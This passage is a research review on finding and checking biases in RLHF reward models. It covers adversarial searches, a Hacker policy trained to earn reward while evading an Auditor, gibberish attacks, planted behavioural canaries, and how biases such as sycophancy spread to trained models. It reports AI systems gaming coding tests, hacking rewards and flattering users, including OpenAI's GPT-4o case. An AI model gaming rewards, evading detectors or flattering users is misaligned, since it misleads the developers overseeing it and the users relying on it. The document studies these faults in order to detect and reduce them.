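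Adv-RM's main limitation is that it can't find faults that both reward models share. If both overrate long responses, their scores for those responses won't disagree. Biases from widely used preference data are therefore among the hardest for Adv-RM to find.

### Training an exploiting policy against a detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector. They train two models against each other while leaving the reward model unchanged. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high rewards. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's last hidden state h and estimates the probability A(h) that a response deserves its score. The Hacker maximises the average of

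$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h)$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. The logarithm is near zero when the Auditor accepts a response and strongly negative when it flags one. With λ_A at 0.5, as in the experiments, an estimate of 0.9 costs the Hacker 0.05 points and an estimate of 0.1 costs it 1.15. The Hacker therefore does best with responses that score well and escape detection, and the Auditor keeps learning from them.

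The Auditor needs examples of both deserved and undeserved scores. For the first, Beigi and colleagues use responses that people preferred. For the second, they select the Hacker's responses with a high value of

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

G measures how far a response's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. C compares two directions in the reward model's hidden states, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. C is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is 2. S is then 1.6 if C is 0.2, but only 0.2 if C is 0.9. The selection favors responses that get very high rewards in an unusual way, which could include responses that are truly better than the preferred one for a new reason.

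Once the Auditor is good enough, Beigi and colleagues freeze it and train an ordinary policy on the reward multiplied by A(h)^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In their tests, good responses kept about 80% of their reward and exploitative ones kept 5 to 7%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on Hacker responses | With the Auditor |
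|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Games coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the Auditor was also nearly as helpful as the one from ordinary training (78.6 compared with 79.2). Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models shared the biases in their training data, the weakness Bukharin and colleagues had acknowledged. The fourth column, in which the Hacker's responses serve only as extra training data, shows that the improvement comes partly from better examples and partly from the Auditor's continued supervision.

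These results are limited evidence about discovery, because sycophancy, length and gaming of coding tests were all known problems, and Beigi and colleagues don't report a new one. The results show that an Auditor can recognize faults it hasn't trained on, but only if they are similar enough to the ones it has. When it trained on sycophancy and was tested on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When it was transferred to or from coding, its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. An unanticipated bias might resemble the training examples even less.

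Bad responses are easier to recognize in tasks where a program or a proof can check correctness, but most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked this way. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar game for reward models that check individual steps of reasoning. A generator changes a correct step into an incorrect one and tries to get the reward model to accept it.

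### From failing examples to a named bias

All these methods return responses that a reward model misjudges, but don't explain why. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that finding the reasons would require a further analysis of attributes. A developer can still retrain on the examples, but won't know what the retraining has fixed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that training a model to resist one kind of attack often fails to protect it from others, and that combining several kinds of training worked better.

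It can be hard to get from an example of an overrated response to a description that predicts the rewards of new responses. In one case, a user asked how to steal personal data, and REFORM produced a badly spelled response that scored 6.03, compared with 3.38 for the preferred response. Pathmanathan and Huang label this failure "misspellings", but the response also mentions several techniques, uses technical words and starts to give step-by-step instructions, and any of these could have raised the reward.

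Some of the refusals that scored too low are also full of misspellings, so misspellings can't simply raise the reward. They may not affect it at all. In the published code, the decoder samples among the five tokens instead of always taking the best one, which lets in unlikely tokens and probably causes some of the misspellings. Counterfactual pairs with and without misspellings would show whether they affect the reward.

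Thousands of failures are too many to examine one by one. Researchers who study other kinds of AI failure often have a language model describe each case, group similar descriptions, and name the groups. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, GPT-4o-mini described what had gone wrong in 700 failed conversations, without a list of possible failures to choose from. A program then turned each description into a list of word frequencies and sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centers. A language model then named the clusters. A rule against vague names kept it from calling every coordination problem "verification" and led it to name observable behavior, such as moving without confirming the layout.

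The same procedure could work for reward models:

1. Pair each overrated response with an ordinary response to the same prompt.
2. Have a language model describe how they differ, without suggesting possible biases.
3. Group the descriptions and give each group a specific name.
4. Test each name as an attribute on new prompts, as Wang and colleagues do.

Adversarial search could then supply candidate biases that a language model wouldn't have proposed after seeing only ordinary responses. None of the three groups has done this. Bukharin and colleagues come closest. They describe a fault for each reward model, but they don't test whether adding that fault to new responses raises the reward.

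Checks from other fields would help remove bad names before the last step. *FailureScope* (2026) tests whether clusters of tasks that language models fail reflect a real pattern. It keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles each model's successes and failures among the tasks 1,000 times, and compares the clusters' cohesion in the real and shuffled data. Similarly, one could score every failing response with several reward models and check whether the same models tend to overrate the responses in a cluster. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which covers robot failures, tests whether individual failures can be matched to the named groups. Overlapping or empty names would do badly on such a test.

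A name that passes both checks may still describe something that only correlates with the cause of the overrating, as many of RewardExplainer's explanations seem to have done. The last step should therefore use RewardExplainer's two-way test, which means removing the attribute from the overrated responses as well as adding it to new ones. *TRUE* (2026) applies the same idea to errors in reasoning, adding a suspected cause to problems that a model solved and removing it from problems that it didn't.

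### What gets lost in naming

Clustering favors what is common and easy to describe. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort errors into categories, with instructions that forbid categories such as "Other" and "Unclear" and allow the model to ignore ambiguous cases. This makes the list tidier, but a tool for finding unanticipated biases should keep the cases that fit no category, since some of them may result from an unusual bias.

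The number of clusters also affects what one finds. *The Collaboration Tax* uses 16 because this was the smallest number at which each cluster consisted mostly of one family of tasks. That rule would work poorly for a reward model that overrates the same trait in answers about medicine, politics and travel, because the descriptions would share few words apart from the trait itself, and clustering might sort them by topic and hide the shared trait. The size of a cluster doesn't show how important a bias is, because a search may repeat one successful trick hundreds of times.

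Some faults may have no useful name. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same Skywork model that Wang and colleagues studied. A language model writes an ordinary response, a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write whatever scores best after the shuffle. The nonsense scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

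"Contains gibberish" would describe these responses accurately but would not predict a high score, because random tokens scored −3.4. "Repeats fragments from several languages" is more specific, but a rewriter following it might well miss the particular patterns that raise the score. A developer could still keep the responses as test cases without knowing why they score highly.

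## When a discovered preference is really a fault

A reward model that scores gibberish above GPT-5's answers is plainly faulty. Most reported biases are less clear-cut, and the reports can be wrong. The rewriter may have changed more than the attribute being tested, the judge may have been wrong to count that attribute as undesirable, the description may not match what the reward model responds to, or the effect may be due to chance.

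### Comparing two rewrites

A rewriter that changes an attribute often corrects typos as well, and any rise in reward then appears to come from the attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a remedy: change the attribute, change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used this method.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a case with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, left the others clean, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it gained or lost its opening vowel. There is no reason for a reward model's score to depend on the first letter, so the true effect should be close to zero. These are the scores for one review.

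| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that an opening vowel has no effect on the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by two points. Over the whole set, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

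A little algebra shows why. Suppose the reward is f(w) + g(e), where w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and e stands for everything else that the rewriter might alter. Start with a response that lacks the attribute, and call its other properties e₀. The rewrites have e₁ and e₂. Then

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{original} = [f(1)-f(0)] + [g(e_1)-g(e_0)]$$

$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{second rewrite} = [f(1)-f(0)] + [g(e_1)-g(e_2)]$$

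If the rewriter tends to make the same incidental changes in both directions, the last bracket averages to zero and only the effect of the attribute remains. This assumes that the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but they don't claim that the conditions always hold.

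The first assumption fails when the attribute can't be added without changing something else. Suppose a rewriter adds advice about mental health to "I can't help with that." The second rewrite removes the advice and makes the response short again, so the comparison still includes any reward for the extra length. Rewriting twice therefore can't show whether the Skywork model rewards this advice or just longer refusals.

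The correction can matter a good deal. When Reber and colleagues examined several leading reward models, simple comparisons of natural responses gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. They suggest that such comparisons may account for most of the reported length bias. But even with the same correction, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version much more often than people did. Length bias is probably still present, but smaller than simple comparisons indicate.

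Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. In tests by He and colleagues, 22 to 30% of GPT-4o's explanations that passed the adding test failed the two-way test, depending on the reward model. Some of these failures probably come from side effects of the edit. Others may reflect real preferences that work in only one direction. For example, adding a first caveat might raise the reward, while removing one of several makes no difference.

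Wang and colleagues skipped the second rewrite, partly to save money, but it may be worth the cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### How clean the edited pairs are

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to check that the edited responses had the intended attribute and that the originals lacked it. For 16 of the 17 candidates, it found the attribute in at least 91.8% of the edited responses. The exception was the use of long bullets for TikTok ideas, at 77.3%. A remark praising the user's vigilance was already present in 33.1% of the originals, and encouragement to gather evidence in 16.5%. Pairs in which both versions have the attribute dilute the measured effect, so this problem is more likely to cause a real bias to be missed than a false one to be reported.

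The three rewriters also had to produce similar results. For triple spaces, their distributions of reward changes were almost identical. The share of pairs below any given value never differed by more than four percentage points between two rewriters. For claims to learn continuously, the largest gaps were 14 to 16 points, which chance would not easily explain. The reward for these claims rose on average with all three rewriters, but it seems to depend on the phrasing, which can vary widely.

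GPT-5 mini then rated how close each pair came to differing only in the attribute. Between 95 and 99% of pairs scored nine or ten out of ten. But GPT-5 mini was also one of the rewriters and gave its own edits the largest share of high scores, which weakens this evidence. Wang and colleagues report the ratings by rewriter and not by attribute, so it is unclear how GPT-5 mini rated refusals that had tripled in length.

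In a more convincing blind test, a language model compared original and edited responses and guessed what had changed, without being told the attribute. A second model scored each guess against the true description, and 93% received four or five out of five. The guesses would probably have revealed a large unintended change, but they might have missed a slightly smoother phrase, and a reward model can respond strongly to details that a reader would overlook.

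Scoring the same pairs with other reward models can also help show whether a preference is a fault. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, with the word "AI" in one response and not the other. The study's main reward model scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs, while four outside reward models more often scored the one without it higher. If the responses containing "AI" had been better written, the other four models would probably have scored them higher too.

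### Length and altered answers in BiasScope

Lai and colleagues face a harder version of this problem, because their teacher model rewrites whole answers and tries to make them persuasive. To find out how much of the effect came from length, they cut the rewritten wrong answers back to about their original length and had two judges evaluate them again. Lai and colleagues used RewardBench for this because shortening answers would have interfered too much with the questions in JudgeBench.

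| Wrong answers | Llama-3.1-8B: errors | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens | Mistral-7B: errors | Mistral-7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| The same, cut short | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Rewritten with length bias only | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| The same, cut short | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

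The biased rewrites raised the error rate by about 21 points on average, but by only 2.2 points after the extra text was cut. Cutting therefore removed about nine tenths of the rise, which suggests that length was the main cause on this dataset. Lai and colleagues, who report these figures, conclude that length isn't the main cause.

However, cutting an answer short may also remove the passage that displays the bias, and an answer that stops in the middle looks worse. The last row helps to separate these effects. After cutting, answers that the teacher had only lengthened caused about 2.5 points less error on average than the originals did. Answers with other biases caused more error than these lengthened answers, by 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. The biases therefore seem to have some effect of their own, but a much smaller one than the full rise suggests.

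Length may matter less in the main results, which come from JudgeBench. Lai and colleagues later used the same rewriting method to build a harder benchmark from JudgeBench, and its wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals, compared with more than 30% longer on RewardBench.

A rewrite may also turn a wrong answer into a right one, in which case a judge that prefers it hasn't made a mistake. Lai and colleagues had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether the two answers in each pair agreed. The answers agreed in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). Altered answers can therefore account for at most about two percentage points of the average 6.9-point rise in the error rate. But some of the individual confirmed biases raised the error rate by less than two points, and altered answers could account for that entire increase.

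The problem is also worse among pairs that a judge gets wrong. For the harder benchmark, Lai and colleagues kept 1,341 rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B had judged incorrectly in both orders. Four researchers reviewed these pairs and removed 163 (12%) because the two answers were equivalent. Any collection of a judge's mistakes will also include flawed questions, so human review is worth the effort.

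Lai and colleagues also argue that the biases belong to the judge, not the teacher. They reason that if the teacher were creating false biases, a weaker teacher should create more of them. Instead, the larger of two GPT-OSS teachers found 19 biases in the Llama judge, and the smaller found nine. However, a stronger teacher can also write more persuasive wrong answers, which would raise the error rate regardless of which bias it was supposed to add.

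### Whether the attribute is bad

Even a perfect edit shows only that the reward model favors an attribute. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on their judge to determine whether the attribute is undesirable. They expect any capable judge to reach similar verdicts, but they report no human ratings apart from their own manual check.

This is probably enough for triple spaces, but advice to see a mental health professional is harder to classify. In the published examples, users want confirmation of a conspiracy theory, such as that aircraft trails contain chemicals, but none of them mentions distress. The judge usually preferred the response without the advice. Curious users may well find the advice condescending, but a company could reasonably decide to include it too often rather than too rarely, because frightened users may need it.

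That company might still object to the size of the effect, since the advice raised the reward more than any of the other nine confirmed attributes did. The definition of a bias depends only on which version the judge prefers, so it can't identify a good attribute that the reward model values far too much.

The judge may also be reacting to a clumsy edit. One confirmed attribute is explaining technical terms in brackets, and the judge preferred the version without the explanations about two thirds of the time. In the published pairs, the rewriter explains "computer program" as "software algorithm" and "memory" as "persistent recall", which would not help a reader. The judge might have preferred a useful explanation of a difficult word. Rewriters told to insert text into a finished response and change nothing else will often produce awkward results, which could make harmless attributes look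 bad. Having a language model write responses with the attribute from the start would be a less controlled comparison, but it would show whether the judge still prefers responses without the attribute.

The available comparisons with people mostly show judges being too lenient. Judges accepted sycophancy in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and gibberish in the one by Bukharin and colleagues. There is much less evidence about whether judges also reject things that people like. No published study appears to include human ratings of pairs built from the attributes that Wang and colleagues discovered.

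Such a study would be fairly small. At the scale Bharadwaj and colleagues used, covering the ten confirmed attributes would take 3,000 human judgements. If people agree with the judge, a hundred pairs per attribute would easily confirm that they dislike triple spaces. The same number would barely be enough to confirm that they dislike responses that open with a claim to be an objective AI, because the judge accepted those 39% of the time and the margin of error would be about ten points.

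### Descriptions that miss the real preference

A reported bias can also be real but badly described. For questions about made-up events, Wang and colleagues' search found a preference for short quotations from named officials or organizations. One user asked whether an update to the video game Elden Ring had secretly let players on different systems play together. In the original response, the assistant said it couldn't verify this, and the rewriter added an invented statement from the game's developer.

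Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had a more general preference for invented facts. Before seeing the final test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand, which called for specific details about the fictitious event that are false but not obviously so. The rewriter had to keep the length about the same and couldn't turn a refusal into an answer. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, about twice as much as adding the quotations did, but the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

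This suggests that the quotations were a special case of a broader preference, although adding several false details is also a bigger change than adding one quotation. The preference may be broader still. A reward model can't look up whether an event took place, so it may favor any specific detail, true or false. One could test this by adding true details to answers about real events. If the reward rose just as much, the fault would be that the model doesn't recognize invented details, and penalizing all detail would lower the scores of good answers.

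The history of a search can also show how far a preference extends. The triple-space attribute goes back to one sampled response with a typo, which led the search to try other oddities in the text.

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
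| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two, so it doesn't seem to favor careless writing in general. The preference is apparently for the spacing.

### Lucky candidates

The figures in that table come from batches of at most 32 prompts, so chance affects them heavily. The margins of error in the final test imply that the change in reward for triple spaces has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across pairs. An average over 32 pairs would therefore have a standard error of about 0.43. If a search tried 320 attributes that varied this much but had no real effect, the largest apparent increase in reward would typically be about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.2 points. Triple spaces raised the reward by 1.16 points in the final test, so an attribute with no real effect could easily look as strong during the search.

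The usual remedy is to measure the selected attributes again on new data, and Wang and colleagues did this twice. All 17 candidates passed a corrected significance test on one set of new prompts, but seven failed a stricter final test on another. The judge disfavored ending with "Hope this helps!" in the earlier test but was evenly split in the final one. The effect of triple spaces instead grew, from 0.41 points in the batch where the attribute first appeared to 1.27 in the final test with the same rewriter.

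BiasScope has no such safeguard and accepts a candidate bias after any rise in the error rate. Suppose again that a rewrite changes 20% of a judge's verdicts. At the usual 5% significance level, correcting for the 14 biases confirmed for Qwen3-8B would require the error rate to rise by about 4.8 points. "Moral licensing", with a rise of 0.4 points, and "numerical bias", with 4.2, would both fail. The true threshold would be even higher, because a proper correction would also count the candidates that the search rejected.

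### When two tests of one bias disagree

A bias that passes all these checks may still depend on the test used to measure it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measures gender bias in reward models with two established datasets. WinoGender has sets of sentences about people in various occupations, and the sentences within each set differ only in the pronoun. StereoSet gives two continuations of a short passage, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

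ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, looked almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender, where it preferred the female version about 51% of the time. But on StereoSet it preferred the stereotype in about 67% of the gender pairs, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. Across 16 reward models, the strength of bias on the two tests was only weakly correlated (0.38), and that correlation could be due to chance.

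The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. A reward model that preferred "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could show no overall pronoun preference on WinoGender while following both stereotypes. Averages on StereoSet can also hide opposite biases. A Skywork model older than the one Wang and colleagues studied chose the stereotype in about 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but it favored stereotypes about gender (64%) and professions (58%) and avoided those about race (43%) and religion (40%).

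The wording of the prompt can also change a model's preferences. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, between 9% and 32% of decisions on WinoGender changed, depending on the model. The Skywork model's preference for male versions fell from 73% to 61% of pairs.

The prompt made an even larger difference in a test of everyday moral judgement. Every prompt asked the same question, and the reward model scored each description of an action as if it were the answer. With this setup, INF-ORM-70B, which had once led the RewardBench ranking, gave the morally acceptable action the higher score in only 39% of pairs. When the prompt included an explicit instruction, the figure rose to 99.6%. A discovery tool that used only the first prompt would have reported that the model prefers immoral actions.

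## Whether discovered biases reach the models trained on the reward

A genuine bias may never affect users. During training, the reward model scores only the responses that the policy writes, so a preference for something the policy never writes has no effect. Wang and colleagues found no triple spaces in their sampled responses, and they acknowledge that a policy may not learn some of the biases they discovered because its own text may look nothing like the edited responses.

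On one view, an audit should concentrate on attributes that a policy is likely to produce, because developers have limited time and correcting one bias can make another worse. Wang and colleagues instead want to know about a wide range of biases, because it is hard to predict which will appear during training, or when. Simple calculations and a few experiments can settle part of this disagreement.

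### Starting rate, reward and optimization

A bias is more likely to reach users if the starting policy often produces the attribute, if the attribute gains a lot of reward, and if developers optimize hard. Best-of-N selection is the simplest case. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 has an attribute. The chance that at least one of 64 samples has it is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 0.062$$

Even if the reward model scored the attribute above everything else, users would see it in only about 6% of answers. If the attribute added one point to the reward, and rewards for the same prompt followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, they would see it in about 0.3%. By contrast, an attribute found in one response in ten is almost certain to appear among the 64 responses.

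Training can have a much larger effect. If an attribute adds b points to the reward of otherwise similar responses, the ideal policy multiplies the attribute's odds by e^(b/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The table shows how often the ideal policy would produce an attribute worth one point.

| Share of responses at the start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
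|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A real policy also has to produce the attribute before training can reinforce it. A training run with 100,000 responses would contain about 100 examples of a one-in-a-thousand attribute, but probably none of a one-in-a-million attribute. The policy might still learn the rarer attribute gradually if a milder, more common version also earns extra reward.

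Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general formula. If a share p of the starting policy's responses has an attribute, the ideal policy changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses with the attribute, m₀ is the average over responses without it, and Z is the average over all responses. The product p(1−p) is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never produces the attribute.

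This formula compares natural responses, whereas bias strength is measured on counterfactual pairs, so the two can disagree. If a policy's better answers also tend to contain a certain phrase, training will make the phrase more common even if the phrase itself has no effect on the reward. Counterfactual pairs show whether an attribute itself raises the reward, but predicting how much it will spread also requires knowing which other attributes tend to appear with it.

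An attribute's average effect on reward can also mislead. Suppose every response without an attribute scores 1, while 95% of those with it score 0 and 5% score 4. The attribute lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.2, so a search for high bias strength would discard it. But if 10% of responses have the attribute before training, the ideal policy produces it 8% of the time when β is 2 and 69% of the time when β is 0.5, because strong optimization favors the few responses that score 4.

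Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps predict behavior. They took factual questions in which the user states or implies a wrong answer and, for each, had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward gap is the difference in average score between the two sets. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The responses used to measure the gaps came from a different language model than the one used for best-of-N selection, so a developer may not need to repeat the measurement for every policy.

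### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues examined five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They used questions with known answers. To test for length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to a math problem with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a wordier version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. To test the effect of uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. To test for sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the reward model otherwise got right.

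| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer when concise | When wordy | Points of accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |

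DeBERTa has the familiar preference for long answers. The four newer models prefer short ones, probably because their developers chose training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy on multiple-choice math questions depends on the position of the correct option. The standard deviation across the four positions was 8 to 28 points. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the other models favored the first option over the last.

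The second new bias concerns writing style. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated how much more likely a response was under that model than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence than counterfactual pairs would give, because Qwen2.5-7B is newer than some of the other models, such as Llama 2, and responses in its style may be better.

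To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the reward model's final hidden states for responses with the attribute, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to a direction d of length one. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h. With a linear reward head whose weights are w, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - (d \cdot h)(w \cdot d)$$

The correction raised the Allen model's accuracy on wordy answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and nearly eliminated the penalty for sounding unsure in all five models. Correcting for length, uncertainty and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

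It worked less well for position and failed for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B accepted a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had the answer wrong and the user suggested the right one, acceptance also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, because the direction doesn't separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones.

Policies could easily produce responses that trigger most of these biases. Every response has a length, and a policy answering a multiple-choice question has to pick an option in some position. But Fein and colleagues didn't test whether trained policies learn the biases. Their closest test was best-of-N selection, in which a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 807 math problems. Correcting for length raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

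Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average for the other four stayed at about 69.4%. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models, so length had little influence on which answers they selected.

A measured bias can have little practical effect. The Allen model's accuracy fell by 25 points when correct answers were wordy, yet correcting the bias didn't help it select better math answers. The small Llama model probably wrote few answers like the 477-word rewrites. On open-ended prompts, where length can vary more, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected version's selections for four of the five reward models, but the uncorrected version's for the Allen model.

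### What policies learn in training

A strong bias can also leave a trained policy unchanged. Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of an answer to the unsure one in at least 87% of cases on every benchmark. But in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, which used this reward model, the policy's stated confidence rose only when the penalty was applied. Stated confidence differs from hedging, and it started high, so it may have had little room to rise.

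The experiment also supports a broad audit, because changing the reward can activate a bias that previously had no effect. Changing the starting policy can do the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, overcorrect or shift the problem to another attribute, depending only on the starting policy.

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a bias and followed it through training. They wanted a way to detect whether a company had trained on private documents, so they put a rare marker in some documents and rewarded the use of an unusual pattern, such as a string of emoji, in responses to them. With the marker in 1% of the training examples, reward models scored the pattern about half a point higher when the marker was present. After training, the marker made the policy only 8 to 13% more likely to produce the pattern.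 The effect disappeared when fewer than 0.1% of examples had the marker.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens biases and passes on about 17 to 23% of the signal. However, they get this figure by dividing a change in log-probability by a change in reward. For an ideal policy, that ratio depends on β, so the same bias could have a much larger effect in a run that optimizes harder. The experiments also used models with only 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a shift in annotators' preferences could pass through a reward model to a policy, and concludes that the size of the effect in real systems remains unknown.

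Common biases clearly reach policies. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies on a reward model before and after correcting its biases, and the corrected version made them less wordy and less sycophantic. Repairing rarer faults in a reward model with REFORM's examples made the policies trained on it only slightly less harmful.

### Two habits that OpenAI traced to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company released it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the trained model's behavior depends on the total reward for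 an attribute, and an audit of a single reward model could miss a problem that appears only when developers combine several.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward.

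The second case is much closer to an unanticipated bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An investigation later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

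OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison used naturally occurring outputs, which may also have differed in playfulness or quality. Still, the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which supports the explanation.

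The habit also spread to prompts that didn't ask for the Nerdy personality, where mentions grew by almost the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks reusing the models' outputs as training data reinforced the habit, and the company found many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and used the words even more often than its predecessor.

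Auditors who measured only how often the first policy mentioned goblins would probably have dismissed the bias. A playful prompt made such metaphors more likely, the reward scored them higher, and reused outputs may have given the next model a higher starting rate. A bias can therefore become easier for training to reach from one model to the next. But these two cases can't show how often reward biases reach trained models, because companies have little reason to investigate biases that never change a model's behavior.

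### Weighting biases by how reachable they are

A test set could give more weight to biases that training is likely to amplify. A developer would sample responses from the starting policy, score them with the uncorrected reward model, and mark which ones have each attribute. The predicted share after training is then

$$q = \frac{\sum_i A_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

where A_i is 1 if response i has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The calculation is done separately for each prompt and averaged. The weight could be the increase from the starting share to q, multiplied by a rating of how much harm the attribute does.

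The weights depend on how hard the developer plans to optimize. Suppose one attribute appears in 20% of responses and adds half a point of reward, while another appears in 0.1% and adds two points. With β at 0.5, the first attribute's frequency rises by 20 percentage points and the second's by 5. With β at 0.2, the increases are 55 and 96 percentage points, so the rarer attribute should get the higher weight. Developers should therefore calculate the weights for several values of β.

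The predictions also need checking against actual optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. The same tests could show which biases carry over from the reward model to the policy.

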